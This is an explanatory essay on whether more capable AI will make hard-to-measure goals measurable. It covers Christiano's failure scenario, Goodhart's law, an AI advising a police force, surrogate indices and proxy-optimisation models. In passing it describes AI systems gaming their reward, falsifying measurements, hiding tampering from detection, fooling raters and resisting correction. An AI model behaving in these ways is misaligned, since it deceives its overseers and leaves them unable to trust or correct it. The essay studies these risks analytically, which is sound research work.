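# Whether better measurement by capable AI will leave any goals hard to measure

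## What makes a goal hard to measure, and why it matters for AI

Most of today's AI systems owe their abilities to training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system to score better on some measure. Training works best when the score is accurate and quick and easy to get, as when a chess program wins or loses, or code passes or fails its tests. Many things people care about have no such score. For example, nobody can tell right away whether a new policy made a city safer, and people may disagree about how to judge it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, therefore ask what will happen to hard-to-measure goals as AI takes on more decisions, and whether more capable AI might solve the problem by measuring better.

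### Christiano's argument

A common starting point is *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). Its first part begins with a voter, Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, or can build a model of Bob and use it to find what would persuade him. These methods don't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. The helper has to understand why a given kind of help would do Bob good.

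Christiano argues that trial and error favours goals with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and that machine learning, which is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, will therefore widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. It will also strengthen companies and governments that already favour measurable goals. People will try to use this power for things they care about by choosing measurable stand-ins, such as profit for value to customers or the number of complaints for the quality of policing. These will work for a time, but as the systems grow stronger, the easiest way to improve the number will less and less often be the way people had in mind. In the policing example, Christiano expects officials to hide failures and suppress complaints, creating a false sense of security.

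People will notice some of this and fix the measures. But the fixes will eventually become too complex for unaided human reasoning, and people will hand that job too to trial and error, aimed at some other easily measured objective. There may be no single moment when people lose control, and for a while they really will be getting richer.

Christiano illustrates the gap with pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and improving a person's reported life satisfaction versus helping that person live a good life. He lists these pairs as instances of one problem, but preventing crime and helping someone live a good life are hard to measure for quite different reasons.

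The post is a forecast without data, describing what Christiano expects if alignment fails. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) pointed out that Christiano had not made clear why people could not change course once they saw the harm, and proposed five mechanisms. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind those that do not. People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. The visible numbers keep going up, so it stays unclear whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems. Finally, the systems themselves may resist correction. Christiano has since written that the last of these, power-seeking by misaligned AI, is the main thing that would make the problem permanent.

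### Reward, proxies and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, an AI system produces an output, such as a move in a game, an answer, or a plan. A program then assigns the output a number, called the *reward signal*. An algorithm slightly changes the system's internal settings to make outputs like those that earned high numbers more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. A quality that never changes the reward signal does not affect this training process, even if the developers hoped the system would learn it.

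In a video game, the reward signal can be the points. Helpfulness has no such score, so developers ask people to judge answers. Because people cannot judge every output of a long training run, developers collect a limited number of judgements, typically by asking raters which of two answers is better, and train a second AI model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The first model is then trained on the reward model's scores. These scores predict people's opinions of an answer and do not directly measure how the answer affects anyone's life.

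The *true goal* is what people want to bring about. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in its place, such as a count of complaints or a reward model's score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for whatever scores highest on a measure. Proxies often work well under light pressure and fail under heavy pressure. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the true goal once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) explain that a metric can help to improve a system up to some point, after which further optimisation is useless or harmful. They distinguish four ways this can happen: noise in the measure, extreme cases, correlation without causation, and deliberate gaming.

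### An AI that advises a police force

Suppose a police force in England uses an AI system to advise on where to send patrols, which reports to follow up and how much to spend on prevention. The developers have to decide what to reward the system for.

Recorded crime is the easiest measure to collect. Officers log offences in the course of their work, and forces send provisional figures to the Home Office, the interior ministry, every month. But the count omits crimes that victims don't report or officers don't record. *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a guide to the quality of the figures from their publisher, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes these omissions. Victims reported about 42% of comparable crimes to the police in the year to March 2026. A national inspection in 2014 found that police recorded 81% of the offences they knew about and should have recorded,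 and 67% of the violent ones. If the 2014 rate still held, the count would include roughly a third of comparable crimes. Recording has improved since then, but unevenly, which creates a further problem.

Recorded crime can rise because police record it better. Police in England and Wales recorded 4.2 million crimes in 2014/15 and 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, according to the British broadcaster LBC, which cited a judgement by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that better recording standards account for much of the rise. Over roughly the same years, the survey of victims showed a fall. ONS estimated 9.7 million incidents in the year to June 2026, 14% fewer than in the year to March 2017. A reward for lowering recorded crime would have penalised police for keeping better records.

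That survey, the Crime Survey for England and Wales, is the more expensive choice. Interviewers ask around 31,000 people aged 16 or over about the previous twelve months, including incidents that nobody reported. ONS regards it as the most reliable guide to long-term trends in common crimes, because changes in police practice do not affect it. *Contract for the Provision of Crime Survey for England and Wales*, a notice on the government's Find a Tender site, lists the value of the work as £40,678,319 before tax. A notice on Contracts Finder (2024) gives the term as October 2023 to September 2027, so the work costs a little over £10 million a year, or more than £300 an interview if all the money were spent on interviews.

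The survey is still a proxy. It leaves out businesses, tourists, children under 16 and people in prisons or care homes. Its response rate fell from 70% in the year to March 2019 to 48% in the year to March 2026, although ONS's own review found little effect on the reliability of the estimates. The sample also contains so few robbery victims that ONS prefers the police figures for that crime, so spending more does not give a better measure of every crime.

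Both measures are proxies for actual victimisation, the crimes people suffered whether or not they told an officer or an interviewer. Nobody has the full list, but each burglary either took place or did not. Residents presumably want something broader, a safe city worth living in, which no survey defines.

### Five sources of difficulty

Some outcomes can only be measured after a long delay. The survey estimate that ONS published in October 2026 came from interviews held between July 2025 and June 2026, about crimes between July 2024 and May 2026. When it was published, the most recent crimes were about five months old and the oldest were more than two years old. That delay is tolerable for judging a change in patrols. But if the developers want to update the advisory system this spring, the survey is useless for judging a youth programme that might cut crime in ten years' time.

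Other goals are expensive to measure, and what counts as expensive depends on the stakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on which tasks AI will automate and which results people will be able to check, states this as a formal condition. Let c_H(i) be the cost to a human expert of verifying the outcome of task *i* within an acceptable time, and let B be the most that anyone will pay for the check. People can verify the outcome in practice only if c_H(i) < B. A check that arrives too late does not count. So a goal can become easier to measure without changing, for example if interviews get cheaper or the budget grows.

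An outcome can also be hard to measure because the people who know about it don't disclose it. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report on the US national victim survey, shows that police learned of about 73% of robberies but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims may not want to tell an interviewer either. ONS warns that face-to-face questions understate domestic violence for this reason, so it relies instead on a section that respondents complete privately on a tablet, which captures some of the cases that interviews miss.

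Hidden outcomes are harder to measure when a policy changes how much people reveal. Weisburd and Gill (2020) argue that community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, probably makes the public more willing to cooperate with the police. Calls for service and recorded incidents can then rise or stay level even where crime has dropped. Weisburd and Gill's experiment in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, led them to rethink the firm conclusion of earlier reviews that community policing does little to prevent crime. Even if nobody cheated, an advisory AI system rewarded for low counts of calls and incidents would learn to steer the force away from community policing.

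Tampering is different because someone with a stake in the reading alters it. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse studied Compstat, a system for managing police by their crime statistics. Her model shows how monitoring by numbers can lead even public-spirited officials to focus on work that does not serve the public. Manipulation is hard to study because researchers see only the altered data. Eckhouse measured it by using the fact that American police departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they conclude it did not occur, but cannot do this with other violent crimes. Clarke adds that a police chief who sees the perverse effects of a target may still be unable to act, because a rise in reported crime would hurt the chief's career.

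Clarke thought tampering would be harder to catch in an AI system, because outsiders can usually work out what human institutions are doing, whereas machine-learning systems are opaque. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that an AI system is easier to inspect than a human brain, so the answer depends mostly on whether the AI replaces one employee or a whole institution. Clarke largely accepted this.

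The essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes the strongest form of the worry. An AI system that is supposed to make a website faster might falsify the loading times. If its developers retrain it and then find fewer such incidents, they can't tell from the count whether the system has become more honest or better at avoiding detection. Tampering can increase because the system being measured has become more capable, whereas the price and delay of measurement do not.

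Finally, the concept being measured may not settle what counts. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who steals from a shop and uses or threatens violence against staff has committed robbery of business property. According to ONS, that clarification contributed to a 67% rise in such robberies recorded by police, to 31,089 in the year to June 2026. Some of the increase therefore came from a decision about how to apply a word. A ministry can settle what counts as robbery by rule without much harm. But two residents might agree on every fact about burglaries, cameras, street searches and rents and still disagree about whether their city is worth living in, and a ministry that settled that question by rule would only be choosing one resident's view.

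### Costly observation and conceptual indeterminacy

A complete and accurate record of everything that happened in the city over ten years, with unlimited time to study it, would settle how many burglaries took place. Estimating how many the AI system's advice prevented would also take modelling, since a prevented burglary leaves no trace, but that question has an answer too. *Costly observation* is this kind of difficulty, which more time, money, data or modelling would remove because there is a fact to find. The two residents could still disagree after studying the record because of *conceptual indeterminacy*, the difficulty that remains when all the facts are known but the concept does not settle what counts.

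When an outcome is slow, expensive or hidden, there is a fact to find, but it is hard to observe. The same is true of tampering, where a fact lies behind the false reading, though how hard it is to find depends on how much effort someone puts into concealing it. Christiano's pair about crime mostly involves facts of this kind, but his pair about life satisfaction only partly does. A man's friends or doctor might find out whether he is lonely, but the question of how a quiet life compares with an ambitious one may have no answer.

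### Three views and five questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what more capable AI will do to it.

On the *improvement view*, capable AI will learn to measure whatever is merely slow or costly to observe, by predicting long-term outcomes early and gathering evidence far more cheaply than a survey firm. Only goals that are impossible to measure even in principle would then remain at risk.

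On the *proxy view*, any measure that developers use to train an AI system, however sophisticated, is still a proxy for the true goal, and a strong enough search will find the cases where the two differ. Better measurement changes which cases these are but does not eliminate them.

On the *race view*, measurement improves but falls behind what AI systems can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes this as a gap between the share of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a human wage and the share whose outcomes people can afford to verify.

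The three views part on five questions:

- Which kinds of Goodhart failure shrink as measurement improves? More interviews would reduce the noise in a victim survey. It is much less clear that they would help against a police force that had learned to discourage complaints.
- Can developers make what an AI system knows part of what it earns reward for? The advisory system might predict perfectly well that a plan will lower the count and leave victims no better off, while its reward signal depends on the count alone.
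- Can raters stay ahead of the parties they rate? The people who check the police plans may have AI help of their own, but so does whoever writes the plans.
- Can prediction markets, in which people bet on future outcomes, measure long-run welfare in time to steer by it? If they can, the youth programme need not wait ten years for its verdict.
- Do some goods lack a definite fact to measure? If a city worth living in is one of them, no instrument will find the answer, and someone will have to decide what the police should aim for.

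## The case that capable AI will measure whatever is merely slow or costly to observe

On the improvement view, the ten-year wait for the youth programme's results is a practical obstacle that more capable AI will wear down. Several writers have defended parts of this view, and their claims fit together into one argument:

1. Analysts can estimate slow outcomes from early ones.
2. Checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it, so people with AI help can judge results that they could not have achieved themselves.
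3. Skills that an AI system learns on tasks with quick feedback carry over to tasks with slow feedback.
4. People notice when a measure misleads them, and drop it.

If all four claims are true, estimating and checking would supply the measurements. Where measurements still came too slowly to train on, the system's skills would carry over. If that failed too, people would see the damage and change course.

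Economists have tested the claim about slow outcomes against real results, but the other three claims rest mostly on examples and on arguments among a few researchers.

### Estimating slow outcomes from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the effect of a treatment, meaning any intervention, on an outcome that lies years ahead. The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that shows who received the treatment and how people did soon afterwards, but whose late outcome is not yet known. The other consists of older records that show both the early results and the late outcome for a different group of people, but need not show who was treated. Researchers call the early results *surrogates* because they stand in for the late outcome.

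Write S for a person's early results, X for characteristics the person had beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. From the older records, researchers estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome among people with early results s and characteristics x. This is the *surrogate index*. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's. If chance decided who was treated and the index is a simple weighted sum, the estimate becomes

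effect on Y = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …,

where each weight γ comes from the older records.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the youth programme, that in the older records each extra day a thirteen-year-old spent at school was associated with 0.01 fewer convictions by the age of 25, and each early arrest with 1.5 more. A trial finds that the programme adds ten school days and prevents 0.1 arrests per child. The estimated effect is 10 × (−0.01) + (−0.1) × 1.5 = −0.25, or 0.25 fewer convictions per child, and the police force has this estimate a decade before it could count the convictions.

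The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, no hidden factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how they do, which random assignment guarantees. Second, *surrogacy* requires that, among people with the same early results and background, whether someone was treated doesn't help predict the late outcome. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early results. The youth programme would break this assumption if it also gave children a mentor who kept them out of trouble at twenty without affecting their attendance or arrests. Third, *comparability* requires early results to predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data. That would fail if police had since stopped arresting children for minor offences, because an arrest would now be a sign of something more serious.

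Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the early results. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces this to hidden causes that the early and late outcomes share. For example, people with a lot of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year. Part of the link between this week's use and next year's is then due to free time, so the index overestimates what a change to the website will achieve. At worst, the estimate gets the direction wrong, as with some drugs that improved a laboratory reading but harmed patients. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method to deal with hidden shared causes.

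Athey and colleagues give an example that matters more for AI. Suppose the older records come from informative advertisements, so that people who click tend to buy. A new clickbait advertisement raises clicks without interesting anyone in the product, so an index built on clicks predicts sales that don't happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, and Athey and colleagues argue more generally that several surrogates are safer than one. A defender of the improvement view can add that a capable AI system could read school reports, case notes and thousands of other early signs that no research team could code by hand, and so miss fewer of the ways a treatment affects the outcome.

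Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment whose late results they already had. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 participants had access to the programme and a control group of 1,040 did not. Employment records for both groups showed that the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Athey and colleagues set the late outcomes aside and tried to estimate that figure from the early quarters. Their older records covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The table compares their index with the simple method of assuming that the effect so far will last.

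| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within half a point of the nine-year result. The simple method needed more than six years of data to come within two standard errors of that result, because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index's six-quarter estimate for earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter compared with a true $249.

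This is good evidence that calculation can sometimes replace waiting, but the researchers already knew the answer when they started. An analyst with one quarter of data would have estimated 1.1 points, which was wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. The analyst could not have learned from the early data that one quarter was too few and six were enough, because surrogacy cannot be tested until the late outcomes arrive. When Athey and colleagues ran that test, surrogacy roughly held from about the fifth quarter. Comparability did not hold at six quarters, though the estimate was still close. They also calculated that, without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of results were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

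They propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against finished experiments. Researchers could then use the six-quarter index to evaluate a new job-training scheme with some confidence, but they could not do the same for a policy unlike any the library covers.

### What happened when researchers waited

Other tests support the same conclusion, with similar limits. A meta-analysis of nine long-running trials in development economics compared surrogate estimates with the eventual results. The surrogate estimates were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, but their standard errors were about half those of the long-term estimates. The error is modest, and it is fairly safe for someone deciding whether to fund a programme because it understates the benefits. The analysis could not establish whether the error grows as the wait gets longer, which the youth programme's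 funders would most want to know.

Companies use the method too. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with two-month results from experiments at Netflix, in which the company showed different versions of its service to randomly chosen users. The index and the two-month result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the index look a little better than it is, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would also have been right most of the time. The two-month results supported 79% of the changes that the index would have led Netflix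 to launch, and the index caught 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported.

The broadest recent evidence is a report of practitioners' beliefs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms have strong reasons to be good at measuring long-term effects. Those with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. These experiments typically last between three days and three months, but the platforms care about results over quarters and years.

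The participants agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. Microsoft, for instance, found no experiment in which a significant early result later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the early value of the measure they care about. This seems to conflict with GAIN, where that method badly misestimated the size of the effect for years. But participants mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the right decision, and California would still have concluded correctly from the simple method that the programme helped.

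Some short-term effects did later reverse, mostly in experiments on the quality of content, which is harder to measure than clicks. Facebook removed some quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active than everyone else after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy and lost 0.5% of viewing time in three weeks, but by three months viewing time had passed the comparison group's. An AI system that learned from the first month's figures would have reached the wrong conclusion at both companies.

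One participant described how a surrogate can fail because people act on it. A team finds that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the early number but stops it from predicting later activity. This is the same problem as clickbait, except that the team itself created the misleading treatment.

Sigerson and colleagues also report two findings that bear on whether better AI would help. First, participants distrusted elaborate "black box" indices because nobody could explain why one had moved. Better explanations might fix that. The second problem is harder to solve. To learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, so an AI system that weighed thousands of early signs would need thousands of ten-year trials. Otherwise it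 would have to rely on ordinary records, where hidden common causes can distort the results. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records, including ones with rich statistical controls, often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction wrong. The workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Platforms have a few of those, but a police force seems unlikely to accumulate many.

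### Checking and producing

Measurement can also be expensive because it needs expert judgement. One argument for the improvement view here comes from Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written when he was working on alignment at OpenAI. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation, meaning that judging a piece of work takes less skill and effort than producing it. If he is right, people can reward outputs that pass a check, and so train AI systems on tasks that people could not do themselves. Those systems can then help check still harder work.

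Leike gives several examples of work that is easier to evaluate than to do. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of mathematical problems have solutions that are slow to find but quick to verify. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and managers judge employees in far less time than the employees spend working. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about twelve, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time for the top-rated papers. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees choosing at random would also agree more than half the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers were right,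 since they could share a blind spot.

He himself lists exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scrawl is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check the ingredients without a laboratory, so the market fills with poor products. A malicious AI system could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. He also leaves open how much easier checking is when the checker cannot test the work, for instance because running the code would be dangerous.

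That last question matters most for slow outcomes. The football score, the phone in the hand and the employee's finished work are all available when someone judges them, but a reviewer of the police force's ten-year plan has only the plan. The asymmetry that Leike describes would help reviewers check whether the plan's statistics are sound and its sources exist. It would help them less to predict whether crime will fall, unless they have something like a good surrogate index.

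John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the principle for a different reason. He thinks checking is not easier than producing where the main problem is Goodhart's law. His best-known example, like Leike's phones, is a consumer product. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* criticises the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, which cools the room while drawing hot air from outside into the rest of the house. *Preregistration*, his plan for testing the machine, explains that the flaw survives because buyers feel the cool air and do not think to blame the machine for the warmth elsewhere. Wentworth expects much stronger optimisation to produce a "Potemkin village world", in which all the effort goes into looking good.

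The case is weaker evidence than it sounds that people can't check. One participant in the debate estimated that the design makes the machine roughly 25–30% less efficient than a two-hose model, and thought that the official efficiency rating probably already included the loss. If so, a laboratory had measured the flaw, but buyers paid more attention to the star ratings. The measurement would then have had little effect on what people rewarded, which would be a problem for the improvement view even if its claims about measurement are correct.

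Wentworth also argues that checking is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because their central concepts have precise formulations against which people can check a proof or a program. He thinks alignment has no such formulations yet. An opponent replied that this makes alignment work hard to check, but not as hard as producing it, because even a good formulation is far easier to recognise than to invent. Leike adds that if people could not recognise good alignment work, even a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone. Another commenter pointed out that the trouble may instead be that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily.

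### From quick feedback to slow

Some outcomes will stay too slow or expensive to train on, even with better surrogates and checking. The improvement view can allow for this if AI systems apply what they learn on quick tasks to slow or expensive ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued for something like this in an exchange with Christiano about two years after *What failure looks like*.

Christiano argued that nobody can use trial and error to help Bob decide how to vote. Ngo answered that a system with a detailed understanding of the world would not need trial and error. Developers would train it to reason well on tasks with quick feedback, and it would apply that reasoning to other tasks. Similarly, a person given a few spoken instructions in an unfamiliar job can soon pursue quite subtle aims, including ones that nobody can quantify.

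Christiano agreed that the system would understand what it was doing, but he worried that developers would still choose among systems by trial and error because they don't understand how the systems work. He also accepted that skills could extend to longer tasks. If training works for tasks lasting from a second to a month, a range of about six orders of magnitude, then reaching two years means only about one more. But a system can learn to plan further ahead while still pursuing the goal that its training measured. An adviser trained to lower this month's complaints might become very good at keeping complaints low for a decade. So, he argued, evidence that systems generalise to longer horizons does not show that they generalise from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones.

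Ngo thought the idea of a narrow goal extending to longer periods was too vague to be likely. Cutting reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with cutting it over ten years, so it is unclear what would carry over. A general habit of following instructions could, since developers can supply examples of every sort, but that habit doesn't favour measurable goals. Christiano replied that "do whatever the person giving instructions would rate highly" fits the same examples at least as well. When a system can fool its rater, the two habits lead to different behaviour, and training favours seeking high ratings. Ngo accepted this but noted that a system spends most of its training too weak to fool anyone, and may acquire its basic motives then. Christiano thought models were already beginning to respond to quirks of the rating process.

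Ngo then drew a distinction that he thought Christiano's post had blurred. *Type one* measurements are easy enough to make that developers can use them as training feedback. *Type two* measurements are too expensive for that but good enough to show whether a system already in use is working well. For the police force, a reward model's score is type one, while the victim survey and a ten-year study of the youth programme are type two. Many more things can be measured in the second way, because a developer needs an enormous number of training signals but only a few evaluations of the finished system. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people, to study the effects of the most powerful systems. The system would not have learned to game these evaluations, because no one would have trained it on them.

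Another participant in the discussion estimated that the costs differed by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Christiano expected this difference to matter less than Ngo did, because developers would work to close it. He thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was quite realistic. Developers could also build a reward model that predicts the expensive verdicts.

A surrogate index makes that last step possible by estimating the ten-year result early, which turns a type two measurement into a type one measurement. The better the estimate, the stronger the temptation to train on it. Training on it would give the police force a faster signal but remove the independence that made the slow one trustworthy. Two parts of the improvement view therefore conflict unless developers deliberately keep some measurements out of training.

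Christiano's deeper objection was that type one and type two measurements differ only in how much time and effort they take, while what people really want is something else that they can barely define. He imagined a much easier case, in which developers train a system on human judgements made after a week, check it against judgements made after a year, and care about judgements made after a century. Even then, he saw a significant chance that the system would pass the one-year check and still fail later. This objection applies more strongly to a good life than to burglaries, where the remaining danger is that the system learns to influence the survey.

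Christiano and Ngo were closer to agreement at the end of the exchange than at the start. Christiano doubted that they had a big numerical disagreement. He said he often tells pessimists that a well-behaved generalisation has at least a 25% or 50% chance if people really try, and tells optimists that the chance is at most 50% or 75%. He also called the underlying questions wide open and empirical, and neither he nor Ngo offered an experiment that would settle them.

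### Noticing bad measures

Ordinary good sense is the last safeguard. A critic of Christiano's post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, illustrated this with a story about George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm maximises or minimises a quantity subject to a list of constraints. Dantzig decided to let it plan his meals, gathered careful data on foods, and told his wife that he would eat whatever the computer recommended. The recommended diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet.

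The critic argued that people try a new method everywhere, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Computers turned a huge range of problems into arithmetic, and people did not stop valuing love or justice. The critic added that machine learning was already widespread by the end of the 2010s without any clear sign of Christiano's scenario, and asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement when AI has other weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data.

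One commenter replied that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. The same commenter expected AI to overcome its other weaknesses with time, and thought its difficulty in doing what people mean rather than what they measure was the most likely to persist. Another observed that Dantzig's algorithm only gave advice, so people could find its faults before they did harm. A system that acts by itself can do harm before anyone looks, and its mistakes may be subtler than recommending a vat of vinegar. As a possible early case, this commenter quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media algorithms rewarded for clicks learned to make users more predictable, partly by pushing them towards extreme content. The evidence for that is contested, and the quoted passage includes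 a claim by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI researcher, that the company had changed its approach some time before.

A diner can see the fault in Dantzig's diet more easily than a buyer can see the fault in Wentworth's air conditioner. No one needs an instrument to reject 500 gallons of vinegar. Facebook needed a comparison group, kept for two years, to discover that removing its quality checks reduced activity, and a decision based on the figures after the first month would have been wrong. People do drop bad measures, but for slow outcomes they often need a good measurement to tell that a measure is bad.

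Ngo thought AI would supply such measurements. He expected a highly automated economy to be easier to understand than today's, since officials could track many more quantities and analyse them with machine learning, and he expected people to mobilise against a slow, visible catastrophe. Christiano thought that even if AI improved people's ability to steer, human reasoning would still weaken relative to automated reasoning, so people could be better informed than ever and have less say.

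Katja Grace argues against leaving hard-to-measure goals out of a calculation when they are the point of the activity. A chief executive would sound ridiculous telling shareholders that nobody can know exactly which decisions raise the company's value, and proposing to make sure meetings end on time instead. If the aim is to increase some quantity, even a poor estimate of it is better than ignoring it. Anyone who believes that another strategy would do better must already have a better estimate in mind. If the police force refused to estimate the youth programme's effect on crime, it would still have to set the programme's budget, and would base that decision on whatever was easier to count.

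Grace's argument does not show that every estimate is worth acting on. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* found that a policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the status quo, while one based on the surrogate index did. Grace's argument is also about a person weighing options that each have an honestly made estimate. An AI system that searched millions of police plans for the one with the highest estimate would tend to find plans whose estimates were too high.

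## The case that a measure used as a target stays a proxy, however good it becomes

A central point of the proxy view is that a search tends to pick plans whose value the measure overestimates. On this view, even a much better measure has flaws that a strong enough search will find.

Much of the case is mathematical. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built simplified models in which one party sets a measure and another pursues it, and have proved what happens in them. Where the proofs are sound, the dispute is about the assumptions. Someone who expects measurement to improve will want to know whether a model keeps both the measure and the resources needed for checking fixed. It also matters whether a small flaw in the measure does a little harm or a lot.

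### Employees with several tasks

Economists studied this problem in employees long before anyone studied it in AI. They call the person who wants work done the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. Earlier models usually gave the agent a single task, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and asked how the principal should pay the agent.

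One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test in order to raise her own performance rating.

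In the model, the agent divides effort among the tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The work is worth B(t) to the principal, who cannot see the effort and observes only signals x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random noise. The wage is α·x + β, a fixed sum β plus a bonus at rate α for each signal. The agent therefore chooses the effort that maximises

α·μ(t) − C(t),

which does not contain B at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that C depends only on the total amount of effort. Attention is then a single stock, and a higher bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

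So a flat wage can be the best contract even when the principal has a good, objective measure of some of the work. More generally, a bonus for one task becomes less worthwhile as the agent's other tasks become harder to measure. An accurate test of creative thinking would therefore weaken the objection to paying for test scores, and the model doesn't rule out such a test. The model supports the proxy view only while some valued task stays hard to measure.

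Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest redesigning jobs so that one employee does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Then a bonus for measurable work doesn't give anyone a reason to neglect the other tasks.

These remedies carry over poorly to AI training. A flat wage works only if employees do some good work without a bonus, as many do. In reinforcement learning, a system learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output. The nearest equivalent to a flat wage is to leave a measure out of training and rely on what the system learned in other ways, for example by imitating people. Developers could also build one system to prevent burglaries and another to maintain residents' trust in the police, but they would still have no score for training the second.

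### Two goods and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by L attributes, each of which people want more of. Limited resources rule out having more of everything, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. People give an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then keeps changing the world until it can raise the proxy no further.

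The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with two goods, happiness and beauty. The same numbers fit the police force if x is burglary prevention, which the developers can measure, and y is residents' trust, which they cannot. The two goods are equally valuable, so the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

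so each extra unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The best the city can do is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

Suppose the city starts with 3 of each, and the AI system's reward depends on x alone.

| Burglary prevention (measured) | Trust (unmeasured) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

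At first the system spends the unused part of the budget and the city gains. After that, it can prevent more burglaries only by taking resources from trust. The number of burglaries prevented rises in every row, so an official who saw only that column would think the system was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

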